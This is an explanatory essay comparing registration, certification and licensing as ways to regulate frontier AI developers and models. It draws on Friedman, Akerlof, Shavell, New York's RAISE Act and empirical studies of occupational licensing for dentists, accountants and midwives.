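# Registration, certification or licensing: three tiers for regulating frontier AI models

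## What do registration, certification and licensing each require?

Registration, certification and licensing are three ways of controlling who may do a kind of work or sell a kind of product. Registration requires being on an official list before or while doing something, but there is no test of quality to get on the list. Certification is an official or private statement that someone or something meets a standard, and those without it may still operate. Licensing forbids an activity to anyone without prior permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw. Economists have studied these rules mostly in occupations, from medicine to barbering.

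The debate turned seriously to artificial intelligence in 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license the development of advanced AI systems. Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) examined four kinds of rule then under discussion: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Some are now law. New York will require the largest AI developers to register by January 2027, and in June 2026 the United States for the first time required a licence for access to commercial AI models.

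### Friedman's three levels

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) set out three levels close to those some American states later adopted. His example of registration is the taxicab. A driver who picks up a passenger at night could easily rob him. If every driver has to be on a list and display a number in the cab, a passenger who remembers the number can help the police find the driver. The authority may charge a fee, but it cannot turn away anyone willing to register, and nobody checks whether the driver is competent.

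Certification adds a test, but people who haven't passed it can still do the work. In most states in Friedman's day, anybody could work as an accountant, but only people who had passed a particular examination could put CPA (certified public accountant) after their names. Clients were free to hire accountants without the letters.

With licensing comes the ban. A physician must get permission from a recognised authority before practising, has to pass tests "ostensibly designed to insure competence", and risks a fine or a jail sentence by working without the licence. (Friedman opposed licensing even for physicians, on economic grounds.)

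Washington State adopted much the same three tiers in its health law in the late 1980s. Under the Revised Code of Washington's *Registration, certification, and licensure*, registered practitioners must formally notify the department of health but need not take an examination. Certified practitioners must pass an examination and meet educational requirements, and only they may use the title. Licensed practitioners must also pass an examination and meet educational requirements, and only they may use the title or do the work.

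### A test that tells them apart

A rule is certification if people without a certificate may still lawfully do the work and lack only a title or seal. If they may not do the work, the rule is registration when the authority must accept anyone who fills in the form truthfully and pays the fee, and licensing when it can refuse such an applicant.

Registration and licensing look alike to anyone who hasn't seen the paperwork. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), a guide for US state governments, classes both as compulsory for practice and certification as voluntary. So if a state revokes a worker's certification, the worker keeps the right to practise, whereas a physician who loses a licence has to stop.

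A credential's name is a poor guide to what it requires. A registered nurse in Minnesota holds a licence, as *State Regulation of Health-Related Occupations* (Sunderman and Klarqvist, 2021) points out. In Illinois around 1960, people had to register to call themselves a "registered physical therapist" but not to practise physical therapy, according to the state act quoted in *The Economics of Occupational Licensing* (Rottenberg, 1962). The Illinois scheme was certification, because it protected only a job title.

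One credential can also belong to different tiers in different settings. A "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to provide certain services in a federally regulated nursing facility, so the National Governors Association counts it as a licence there. Friedman noticed something similar as states reserved more tasks for certified public accountants. The certificate became a licence for those tasks and remained a certificate for the rest.

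Payment rules can further blur the line between certification and licensing. A state certificate may be legally voluntary but still be how a worker qualifies for payment from Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. It still counts as certification because working without it is legal, though an uncertified worker may struggle to make a living.

### Three cases to classify

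Here are three real rules to sort before reading on.

- Minnesota keeps a roster of naturopathic doctors who have met set qualifications. People who are not on the roster may do the same work but may not use the title. The state calls this registration.
- The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* forbids anyone to operate as an airline without an "air carrier operating certificate". Under the U.S. Code's *Air carrier operating certificates*, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues one on finding, after an investigation, that the applicant is properly equipped and able to operate safely.
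- From January 1, 2027, under the New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure*, no large developer of frontier AI models may develop, deploy or operate one in the state without a current "disclosure statement" on file and a payment towards the regulator's costs.

Minnesota's roster is certification, because an unlisted naturopath can still work. The airline certificate is a licence, because operating without it is illegal and an applicant who fails the investigation does not get one.

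New York's rule is registration, though it is harder to classify because it opens with a flat ban, as a licence would, and a developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement a developer files covers details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contact persons. Nothing in the section lets the office refuse a developer that files truthfully and pays, and getting on the list involves no test of a model. State officials also call the process "registration" and have opened it to these companies, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The RAISE Act, which contains the section, also obliges large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but the section does not make those duties conditions for getting on the list.

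Some rules fit none of the three tiers. Minnesota lets people practise acupressure or homeopathy without a licence, certificate or registration, but a regulator can suspend or revoke their right to practise if they break rules of conduct.

### What the rule covers, and who runs it

A regulator that chooses a tier must still decide what the rule applies to. Licences often apply to people, but Rottenberg found that New York City licensed billiard tables, so anyone opening a pool hall needed a licence for each table. He also thought it hard to distinguish licensing an occupation from licensing a business, since "to license banks is to license bankers".

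Aviation law distinguishes more clearly between the things it certifies. The U.S. Code's *Safety Regulation* (2011) sets out separate certificates for airmen, aircraft designs, individual aircraft, airlines and airports. An airline with a valid operating certificate still commits an offence if it flies a plane without an airworthiness certificate or employs a pilot without an airman certificate.

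A licence can also cover a single act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for AI rules, distinguishes a licence to deploy a new model widely from a licence to develop one. A development licence could require the company to protect the model from theft and to assess the risks before a new training run. A legislature that decides to "license AI" has therefore settled little until it decides whether the company, the finished model, the training run or the release needs a licence.

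The tier also does not determine how demanding the test is. Rottenberg observed that a licence for which almost everyone can qualify is a cheap way to enforce rules of behaviour or raise revenue. But if a city caps the number of taxis and owners cannot transfer their licences, newcomers cannot enter the trade, however skilled they are.

Who runs the scheme is a separate choice. It may be a state agency, a board of the profession's own members, or a private body with no state involvement, as with the Good Housekeeping seal for consumer products. Mixtures are common. When Friedman wrote, a private body, the American Medical Association, largely controlled who could apply for a state medical licence. Almost every state required applicants to have graduated from an approved medical school, and the states' lists of approved schools nearly always matched the association's.

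Official statistics can conflate a credential's tier with the type of body that issues it. According to the National Governors Association, the US Department of Labor uses "certification" only for credentials from non-governmental bodies and "license" only for those from government agencies. Washington's state-run certification does not clearly fit either definition.

Auditing, which Stanford HAI discusses alongside registration and licensing, is best seen as a method of checking that can be used in more than one tier. An audit is part of a licence if the law forbids a company to release a model until the model passes, and part of a certification scheme if the company may release a model that fails but cannot display a seal.

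### Approval regulation

Licensing a product based on tests is called approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes such a regime for AI, describes it as one where a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety.

The American system for regulating drugs grew out of a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common streptococcal drug after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject one. In 1962 Congress extended this to 180 days and also required firms to show that the drug works. Licensing the chemist would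 not have provided the product test that was missing in 1937.

A drug maker first runs laboratory studies of dosing and toxicity, then several phases of clinical trials, some with thousands of patients. The FDA then takes six to ten months to decide whether to approve the drug. For a new aircraft, the manufacturer and the FAA work out ground and flight tests for prototypes, and the manufacturer may produce and sell the design once the FAA has verified that it complies. Both agencies keep monitoring products after approving them.

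### The parties and the models

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so the models that qualify change as the technology advances. In 2024, *Certified Safe* gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but newer models have long since overtaken both. Legislators need a criterion they can measure. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, the RAISE Act applies to foundation models (broadly trained models that people can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations.

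A figure like this is a *compute threshold*. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication; 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Because companies plan their training runs, a regulator can apply the threshold before there is a finished model to test. But compute measures the scale of training and only loosely the danger of the result, which *Certified Safe* counts among the main difficulties of its own scheme. Legislators can also set the threshold too high to cover any model. When that proposal came out in August 2024, no existing model had reached the reporting threshold in a US executive order from the year before.

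The *developer* is the company that trains a model and decides on its release, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. New York puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". The law firm Davis Polk explains that the state identifies these developers by revenue.

A *deployer* is a business, professional or public body that uses a model in a product or service, for example a hospital that uses one to draft letters to patients. A company can also deploy models it trains itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

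An *evaluator* is an outside body that tests a model or audits its developer. Evaluators may themselves be registered, certified or licensed. For example, *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (StateScoop, 2026) describes a proposed extension of New York's law that would require independent, state-licensed audits.

The table compares the tiers, whichever of these parties they apply to.

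| Tier | What the authority checks | When | Who checks | What the authority can take away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Identity and contact details, but not quality | Before or during the activity, often with periodic renewal | Usually a government office | Nothing, if the registrant files truthfully and on time; others risk fines |
| Certification | Whether a person, firm or product meets a standard | When the applicant chooses to apply | The state, a professional association or a private body | The title or seal, but not the right to operate |
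| Licensing | Whether the applicant meets the conditions for permission; in approval regulation, the results of tests on the product | Before the activity starts, often with monitoring afterwards | A state agency, or a professional board with the state's authority | The right to carry on the activity |

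## When should each tier help, according to economic theory?

Economists usually justify certificates and licences by pointing to buyers who can't tell good work from bad before they pay for it. A separate argument concerns harm to people outside the deal, a problem that calls for a different tier.

### When buyers cannot see quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose the cars' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. But only the owner knows how good a particular car is, so all cars sell at one price. At a price of 1, owners offer only cars of quality 1 or less. These have an average quality of ½ and are worth ¾ to a buyer on average, so buyers won't pay 1. If the price falls, owners withdraw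 the best of the remaining cars. At any price, the cars on offer are worth less to buyers, on average, than the price, so nobody trades.

Akerlof listed licensing and certificates among the institutions that reduce uncertainty about quality, along with guarantees, brand names and chain restaurants. He also warned that such institutions can concentrate power.

A minimum standard can help in his example. Suppose a regulator bans the sale of cars below quality ⅔, and buyers have plenty of money. At a price of 2, owners will offer every remaining car. Those cars have an average quality of 1⅓ and are worth exactly 2 to a buyer, so the market works again. The ban keeps a third of the cars off the market, including many that would have sold if labelled accurately, but it recovers eight-ninths of the gains from trade that were lost because buyers could not see quality.

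Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that this kind of decline is general in markets where buyers know less than sellers. He found that minimum standards raise welfare in some of these markets, though they are not generally the best possible remedy. He also warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high. In the car example, if the owners of better cars get the minimum raised from ⅔ to 1, average quality rises to 1½ and the price to 2¼, so each of them gains ¼. But the ban then covers half of all cars, and the market achieves only three-quarters of the possible gains from trade. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that certification would probably be better than licensing even where licensing does some good.

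Other economists doubt that hidden quality is enough to justify a standard. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed with Leland that quality declines but denied that this is a sufficient reason for licensing. Stanford GSB (2018) reported a more sceptical model by the finance economist Jonathan Berk and a co-author. In their model, the presence of charlatans lowers prices, so buyers already get a discount for the risk. Driving the charlatans out reduces competition and raises prices, which leaves consumers worse off. Even telling consumers which sellers are good hurts them. This argument covers only harm to buyers, because buyers don't demand a discount for harm to other people.

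In *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing*, Shapiro (1986) compared licensing with certification. He treated licensing as a rule that makes professionals train for longer. Training reduces the temptation to cut corners, which is the "moral hazard" of his title. Certification lets consumers see how much training each professional has had. Both tend to help consumers who care a lot about quality, at the expense of those who would prefer a cheaper service.

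Shapiro argues that licensing may raise the total gains to buyers and sellers when consumers can't observe professionals' training. If consumers can observe it, a licence makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Certification can also be wasteful, because professionals may get extra training just to stand out from their rivals. This waste can make certification worse than either licensing or no rule at all.

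### What Friedman allowed each tier

Friedman accepted several grounds for registration besides protecting taxi passengers. A register of shops that sell firearms may help the police find out who had access to a gun, and a register of retailers helps the state collect sales tax. He still wanted governments to weigh these benefits against the drawbacks, partly because he thought registration tends to be the first step towards certification and licensing.

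He found certification harder to justify because private bodies can usually provide it. Testing laboratories certify products, universities certify graduates, and department stores stake their reputations on what they sell. The exception is when a private certifier can't charge everyone who uses its information, a problem that government certification avoids. For example, if one customer buys a report on local plumbers and shares it with the neighbours, they have no reason to pay for it, and the firm may produce fewer reports than people would be willing to fund.

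The main argument for licensing that Friedman took seriously was *third-party harm*, meaning harm to people who neither sell nor buy the service. His example is an incompetent physician whose badly treated patient starts an epidemic, infecting people who didn't choose that physician. Friedman saw no grounds for a ban when only the patient suffers. If patients know too little to judge physicians, the state can publish the information and let them choose.

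Friedman took that answer too far when he said he found it difficult to see any case in which licensing was justified and certification was not. Certification does not solve his own example of an epidemic, because a certificate informs only the patient and does not protect the people who catch the disease from a patient who chose the cheaper physician.

Friedman's strongest objection to licensing was that politics lets a trade control its own rules, which economists call *capture*. Barbers care intensely about the rules of barbering, but their customers spend too little on haircuts to travel to the legislature and testify. Friedman predicted that members of a trade would press to turn registration into certification and certification into licensing, and would then control who gets in. The people they shut out move to other work and lose interest in fighting the rules. Friedman cited the legal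 scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found in the 1950s that three-quarters of American occupational licensing boards consisted entirely of licensed practitioners.

Rottenberg's encyclopedia entry *Licensing, Occupational* explains how established practitioners gain from licensing. When they ask for licensing, they usually also ask for a "grandfather clause" that exempts them from the test. Newcomers must pay for the extra schooling, which discourages some of them and pushes up earnings. Established practitioners get the higher earnings without paying for the schooling.

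Certification is less useful than licensing to a trade that wants a monopoly, because customers can go to uncertified practitioners if certified ones charge too much. None of this proves that licensing does more harm than good in practice, but Kleiner and Soltas (2022) estimated that, for occupations licensed in only some US states, licensing causes an average loss of 12% of the occupation's surplus.

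### A worked example

Suppose every buyer values a service at 100. A careful provider spends 60 on each job and never causes an accident. A careless provider spends 40 but has a 10% chance of causing one. An accident causes 300 in damage on a high-stakes job and 30 on a low-stakes job. Competition keeps prices down to the provider's costs.

| Provider | Cost | Expected damage, high-stakes | Net benefit, high-stakes | Expected damage, low-stakes | Net benefit, low-stakes |
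|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Careless | 40 | 30 | 30 | 3 | 57 |

Ideally, careful providers would do the high-stakes jobs and careless ones would do the low-stakes jobs, where care costs an extra 20 and prevents only 3 of expected damage. Without a rule, buyers can't tell who is careful. Careless providers can promise care just as convincingly and charge 40, so they get all the work.

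Suppose first that buyers bear the harm. Certification then lets each buyer choose well. High-stakes buyers pay 60 for a certified provider, because an uncertified one would cost them 40 plus 30 in expected damage. Low-stakes buyers hire uncertified providers. Under licensing, low-stakes buyers have to pay for care they don't need, and each loses 17. Certification is therefore never worse than licensing, and the two are equally good only if every job is high-stakes.

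This assumes the certificate costs nothing to earn. If the competition for credentials that Shapiro describes adds more than 10 to the cost of each job, even high-stakes buyers will do better with an uncertified provider.

Now suppose third parties bear the harm. A buyer who hires a certified provider pays 20 more and gets nothing in return, since any accident would harm someone else. Buyers therefore ignore the certificate and hire careless providers for every job. Licensing bars careless providers, but it also bars them from low-stakes jobs, where they are the better choice.

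Whether licensing or certification yields more depends on the share of jobs that are high-stakes. If that share is *s*, licensing yields 40 per job, while certification yields 30*s* + 57(1 − *s*), or 57 − 27*s*. Licensing yields more when *s* is greater than 17/27, or about 63%.

That threshold depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If complying with the licence adds 5 to the cost of every job, the threshold rises to about 81%, and if it adds 10, licensing is never the best option. If the licence adds no cost but a high-stakes accident does damage of 1,000, the threshold falls to about 18%. So licensing can be worthwhile even when dangerous jobs are fairly rare, if the accidents are bad enough.

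### What liability adds, and where it fails

Friedman wanted physicians to be allowed to practise without a licence but to remain legally and financially responsible for fraud and negligence. Holding someone liable requires knowing whom to sue, and a register can provide that information.

Suppose a register always identifies who caused an accident, and the courts make that provider pay in full. A careless provider then has an expected cost of 70 on high-stakes jobs, 40 for the work and 30 for damages, and loses those jobs to careful providers at 60. On low-stakes jobs its expected cost is only 43, so it keeps the work. Each kind of job goes to the right provider, even though buyers still care only about price and no official has judged the providers' quality. Without lawsuits or penalties, the register would change nothing, because careless providers would sign it and carry on as before.

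The arrangement fails if the provider can't pay the full damages. A careless provider with only 150 in assets loses at most 150 in court, so its expected cost on a high-stakes job is 40 + 15 = 55. It again undercuts the careful provider, and its victims recover only half their losses.

The table shows the average net benefit per job under each arrangement, for two different mixes of jobs.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Half of jobs high-stakes | 80% of jobs high-stakes |
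|---|---|---|---|
| Certification, buyers bear the harm | Careful on high-stakes, careless on low-stakes | 48.5 | 43.4 |
| Certification, third parties bear the harm | Careless on everything | 43.5 | 35.4 |
| Licensing | Careful on everything | 40 | 40 |
| Register with full damages | Careful on high-stakes, careless on low-stakes | 48.5 | 43.4 |
| Register, but providers have only 150 | Careless on everything | 43.5 | 35.4 |

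Shavell (1986) analysed this weakness in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability like one that brings $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up dangerous activities they should avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million, which may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses because the utility can lose only what it owns. In the worked example, if a high-stakes accident does damage of 1,000, a careless job costs society 140 for a service worth 100, but the provider with assets of 150 still expects to pay only 55.

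A victim who can't find or sue the provider creates the same problem. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put both weaknesses into one formula. A firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) · *q* · min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the provider spends more on care, *q* is the chance that someone sues, *h* is the harm and *y* is the provider's assets. In the worked example, skipping care saves 20 and brings a 10% risk of an accident, so care is worthwhile only if the provider expects to pay more than 200 after an accident. A provider with assets of 150 can't pay that much. A provider that can afford damages of 300 would still expect to pay only 150 if victims sue half the time. A register can make victims more likely to sue, but it can't increase the provider's assets.

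Governments can try to raise *y* by requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance. In the example, assets of a little over 200 would be enough. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) also found that the best asset requirement is smaller than the full harm. But an asset requirement shuts out some people who ought to be working, such as careful but poor providers.

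The effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can tell which providers are careless. If they can, they will charge the careless provider 30 for each high-stakes job, and careful providers will win the work. If they can't, every provider pays the same premium and the careless one is still cheaper, so victims get compensation but there are just as many accidents as without insurance.

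Regulators can also combine liability with a safety standard that every firm must meet. In a numerical example from Shavell's 1983 model, firms could cause anything from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. Liability alone did better than a uniform standard when firms had $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard did better at $60,000 and 50%. In the first two cases, using both was best. The regulator could then lower the required spending on care from about $86 to $70 or $76, because the threat of lawsuits led the more dangerous firms to spend more than the minimum.

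Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, argued that combining liability with a safety standard also makes sense when some firms are richer than others. Lawsuits can deter the rich firms, and the standard binds those with too little to lose for a lawsuit to deter them. Economists agree less on whether obeying the standard should protect a firm in court. Lenntorp (2009), in *On the joint use of licensing and liability*, thought it should, to reduce litigation. But that protection would remove the firm's reason to do more than the standard requires, and the combination works in Shavell's model because firms have that reason.

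### The questions that decide between the tiers

Five questions follow from the theory:

1. Who bears the harm?
2. Can buyers read the signal?
3. Can the provider pay damages?
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
5. Can the regulator judge quality?

Certification suits services whose buyers bear the harm and can understand what the certificate means. Buyers who can't understand it are like Akerlof's used-car buyers, who can't tell good cars from bad, and a minimum standard is easier to justify for them. If the harm falls on third parties, even a clear certificate gives buyers no reason to pay for care. The choice between a register backed by liability and a licence then depends largely on whether victims can find the provider and collect damages.

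How long a regulator can safely wait depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. Damages and withdrawn permissions both come after something has gone wrong. Rottenberg's entry therefore lists irreversible consequences among the usual reasons for testing people before they start work. But a regulator can also learn by waiting. In the model in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024), better information about harm arrives only once the activity is under way, when stopping it is costly.

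When an activity greatly benefits outsiders, the people who run it don't collect all of the benefit. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) argued in *Regulation with Experimentation* that the law should shield such activities from liability, which might otherwise deter people from running them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) proposed in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial and, after a trial, use the results to decide between full release and withdrawal. Such a trial is useful only if it can't itself do lasting damage.

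The regulator's knowledge matters most for licensing. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, lists it as one of four factors in choosing between liability and regulation. The others are the ability to pay, the chance of a lawsuit and administrative costs. A regulator may know as much as anyone about pasteurising milk, but it is unlikely to know whether a particular tree will fall on a neighbour's garage. If it can't tell how dangerous each firm is, it has to set one standard for all, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

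In the worked example, a regulator that could tell the two kinds of job apart would require a licence only for high-stakes work, and would get the best result without any lawsuits. A regulator that couldn't tell careful providers from careless ones would do badly, because its test would add to everyone's costs and the careless providers who passed would still be the cheapest. If the harm also falls on third parties, is irreversible and is larger than anyone can pay for, none of the three tiers works well on its own.

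## What has licensing done to quality, entry and harm in occupations?

Licensing has usually reduced the number of people in an occupation or raised its prices, and researchers have seldom found that a stricter licence improves the work. The clearest benefit was in midwifery in the early twentieth century, when American states began to license a previously unregulated trade and fewer mothers died. Most of the evidence is American because each state decides which occupations to license and how strictly, so economists can compare states.

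### Entry, employment and pay

Kleiner and Soltas compared whole occupations across US states. Dental assistants, for example, need a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. Comparing licensed workers with unlicensed ones would be misleading, because the licensed workers in the US survey data were older and better educated. They also earned about 30% more, but the licence may explain only part of that gap.

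The study used data on 624,723 workers in 483 occupations from 2015 to 2018. For each occupation in each state, it measured the share of workers who held a government-issued licence. It then examined pay and employment where that share was unusually high for both the state and the occupation. The main estimates leave out occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law.

Moving an occupation from no licensed workers to all licensed workers raised wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. Workers had about 0.4 years more schooling on average. Young people also entered the occupation later, and the extra schooling explains only part of the delay.

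The estimate that licensing costs 12% of an occupation's surplus is based on what people chose to do. Employment fell, which suggests that higher pay did not make up for the cost of qualifying. It covered only an estimated 60% of that cost. Consumers valued the licensed work more, which suggests they thought the service had improved, but this offset only about 80% of the price increase. Workers bore about 70% of the total loss.

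These estimates are probably somewhat too large, as Kleiner and Soltas acknowledge, because some survey respondents misreported whether they had a licence. Only 66% of licensed practical nurses said they had one.

Other work on particular professions also suggests that licensing reduces entry. *Do Tougher Licensing Provisions Limit Occupational Entry* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 1992) found most consistently that a higher failure rate on a state's dental exam deterred people from entering practice there.

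Licensing can also open up a trade. *Provider Choice, Home Births, and Health Outcomes* (Kiser, 2024) found that home births rose by 20–30% when states started licensing midwives who were not nurses. Some economists, including Blair and Chung, suggest that a licence can help minority workers show customers that they are competent.

### Prices and customer satisfaction in home services

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) used data on more than a million requests from across the United States, made on a website where customers describe a job, such as painting a house, and professionals send quotes.

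The researchers first tested whether customers care about licences. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge once it had checked the document, typically about six days later. The length of the delay was unrelated to the professional's quality, so the researchers could compare the chances of being hired just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change, whereas the chance of being hired jumped when a professional received a first review.

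The researchers also surveyed more than 5,200 people (Stanford News, 2020) who had hired someone for home improvements in the past year. Fewer than 1% mentioned licensing among their top three reasons for choosing a professional. Only 61% were sure that the person they hired had a licence, and most of those found out when they signed the contract. Customers may give licences little thought because they assume everyone has one, so these results do not show that licensing is useless.

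To test the laws themselves, the researchers scored each state's rules for each occupation on features such as fees, exams and required experience. Rules of about average strictness required a professional to be 18, pay $206 and pass two exams. Rules one standard deviation stricter were like those for plumbers in Rhode Island, who had to be at least 22, pay $737, pass two exams and have five years of experience.

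A difference of that size meant 2.2% fewer quotes per job and 3.2% higher prices paid. The price increase was concentrated in expensive jobs and reached about 21% for those predicted to cost more than $1,000. The researchers detected no change in the share of five-star reviews, and customers were no more likely to use the site again. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues also report some evidence that consumers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

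This is good evidence about prices and the parts of quality that customers notice, but much weaker evidence about safety. As the researchers point out, a customer may not learn that a roofer ignored basic safety measures until it is too late to write a review.

### Dentists, accountants and teachers

Dental health is easier to measure than customer satisfaction because an examiner can look at people's teeth. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used records of new US Air Force recruits who had grown up under different states' rules. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Tough Licensing of Dentists Does Not Improve Dental Health*, the study classed a state as heavily regulated if it passed fewer than 80% of exam candidates and restricted dentists licensed elsewhere. Lightly regulated states passed more than 90% and accepted at least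 some outside licences.

Kleiner and Kudrle found that tougher licensing of dentists raised prices, but they found no improvement in military recruits' teeth. Dentists needed a licence even in the lightly regulated states, so the study cannot show what would happen without licensing.

The main evidence on accountants comes from an increase in the education they need. Certified public accountants (CPAs), the only people who may audit public companies in the United States, used to need 120 semester hours of college credit, or about four years of study. Florida adopted a 150-hour requirement in 1983 and every other state eventually followed.

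In *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, Barrios (2021) compared universities before and after their states adopted the rule, which they did at different times. The rule reduced the number of people taking the CPA exam for the first time by 15%. The decline included candidates who would have failed all four sections as well as candidates who would have passed all four in one sitting. The exam would have kept the weak candidates out anyway, so deterring them did little for quality, while the loss of strong candidates meant that fewer good accountants entered the profession.

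Barrios then followed the careers of more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states through their online résumés. Those who qualified under the 150-hour rule were not promoted faster and did not stay longer at their firms. They were no more likely to remain in public accounting, and the job descriptions on their résumés were no better written. Promotion is an indirect measure of quality, but it did reveal a difference between other groups of accountants, since those with master's degrees were promoted faster. Barrios warns that résumés may contain errors and that the rule may have had benefits his measures missed.

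*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the extra year reduced entry 13% more among minority candidates than among others, and linked the difference to parents' income and access to financial aid.

More recent work suggests that the 150-hour rule did not help accountants' pay either. Chicago Booth's *Have We Been Overtraining Accountants* describes a March 2026 working paper by Anthony Le and Parth Shah. Workers who had to earn more credits in accounting moved more often between accounting jobs, moved less often to other fields, and earned less. Le and Shah argue that skills useful in only one occupation weaken a worker's bargaining position. According to the article, the rule also did not reduce misconduct by CPAs. At least half the states are now creating routes to a licence that require less education and more experience.

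Teaching is one of the few occupations where stricter requirements seem to have improved quality. Farronato and colleagues cite a 2015 study by their co-author Bradley Larsen, in which stricter teacher licensing was associated with some gains in quality, mostly in high-income areas. Such gains can raise the average without doing much for pupils with the weakest teachers, whom a minimum standard is supposed to protect.

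Larger tallies of the research also show few benefits. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2020) reports that the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, reviewed 19 studies of licensing and consumer outcomes. Three found positive effects, four found negative effects, and the other 12 were unclear, mixed or neutral. But a tally gives a study of a small change to an existing licence the same weight as a study of a new licence.

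### Midwives and maternal deaths

*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) examined the introduction of a new licence. Around 1900, most American women gave birth at home with a doctor or midwife in charge, and many midwives had no formal training. About one mother died for every 150 births. The leading cause was puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants could carry on their hands and clothes.

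Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states began requiring midwives to have a licence. One study compared maternal deaths before and after these laws, using states without a law at the time to account for national trends. It also adjusted for differences such as the number of doctors and the rules for licensing them. Maternal mortality fell by 7–8%, or about 44 deaths per 100,000 births.

The benefit to midwives' own patients may have been larger. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If the laws affected only those births and did not change midwives' share, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%.

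The researchers found that deaths from tetanus and from bacterial infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall when states passed these laws. Those deaths should have fallen too if the states had also been improving hygiene in other ways. Maternal deaths also had not started to fall noticeably in the year before a law took effect.

A midwifery licence was often easy to get. In eight of the 18 states with deaths recorded both before and after the law, a midwife could qualify through basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer. Even these light requirements reduced maternal deaths by about 5%. The estimated effect was larger in states that required graduation from a midwifery school, but the difference could be due to chance.

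Enforcement may also have mattered. The laws reduced maternal deaths by about 9% in towns and cities, where officials enforced them more strictly. The estimate for rural areas was less than half as large and too imprecise to rule out no effect.

The evidence on infants is weaker, because states and cities were running other campaigns to save babies at the same time. Still, in cities that licensed midwives, deaths from diarrhoea fell by nearly 10% among children under two and did not fall significantly among older people, whose health midwives would not have affected.

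Licensing can do harm if it drives out practitioners and leaves patients without care. Anderson and colleagues found no sign that the number of professional midwives fell, and it may have risen slightly. They had no data on untrained women who helped neighbours and relatives, so the laws may still have reduced the total help available.

### Why the findings differ

The table sets out how the rules differed in four of these cases.

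| Occupation | Comparison | What the rule required | Outcome measured | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midwives | New licence against no rule | Often basic instruction in hygiene and danger signs | Mothers' deaths | 7–8% fewer |
| Dentists | Stricter against looser licences | Exams with different pass rates | Recruits' dental health | None found |
| Accountants | 150 hours of college credit against 120 | 30 more hours, which need not be in accounting | Promotion, job tenure and writing | None found |
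| Home services | Stricter against looser licences | Fees, exams, training and experience | Reviews and repeat use of the site | None found |

Introducing a licence can improve quality more than tightening an existing one. Suppose 10 out of every 100 candidates are dangerous, and an exam catches nine of them while passing everyone who is safe. The share of dangerous practitioners falls from 10% to about 1.1%. A second, equally accurate exam for those who passed lowers it only to about 0.1%. If both exams cost the same per candidate, the second costs nearly as much in total but removes about a tenth as many dangerous practitioners. Its effect would also be much harder for researchers to detect.

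Studies of modern health care mostly compare small changes in licensing rules. Anderson and colleagues cite one that found no effect on birth weight or birth injuries when states required certified nurse-midwives to work under a doctor's supervision, and another that found no effect on infant deaths when states stopped nurse practitioners from prescribing controlled drugs. The practitioners in both studies already had professional training and a licence.

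The effect of licensing also depends on what the license requires. Midwives learned to keep clean, avoid unnecessary intervention and call a doctor when a birth went wrong, which directly addressed the main causes of death. The 150-hour rule was much less relevant to good auditing. According to Barrios, an Oklahoma bill requiring the extra hours to be graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, then passed once other higher-level courses also counted. Most states let candidates qualify without taking any more business or accounting courses than before.

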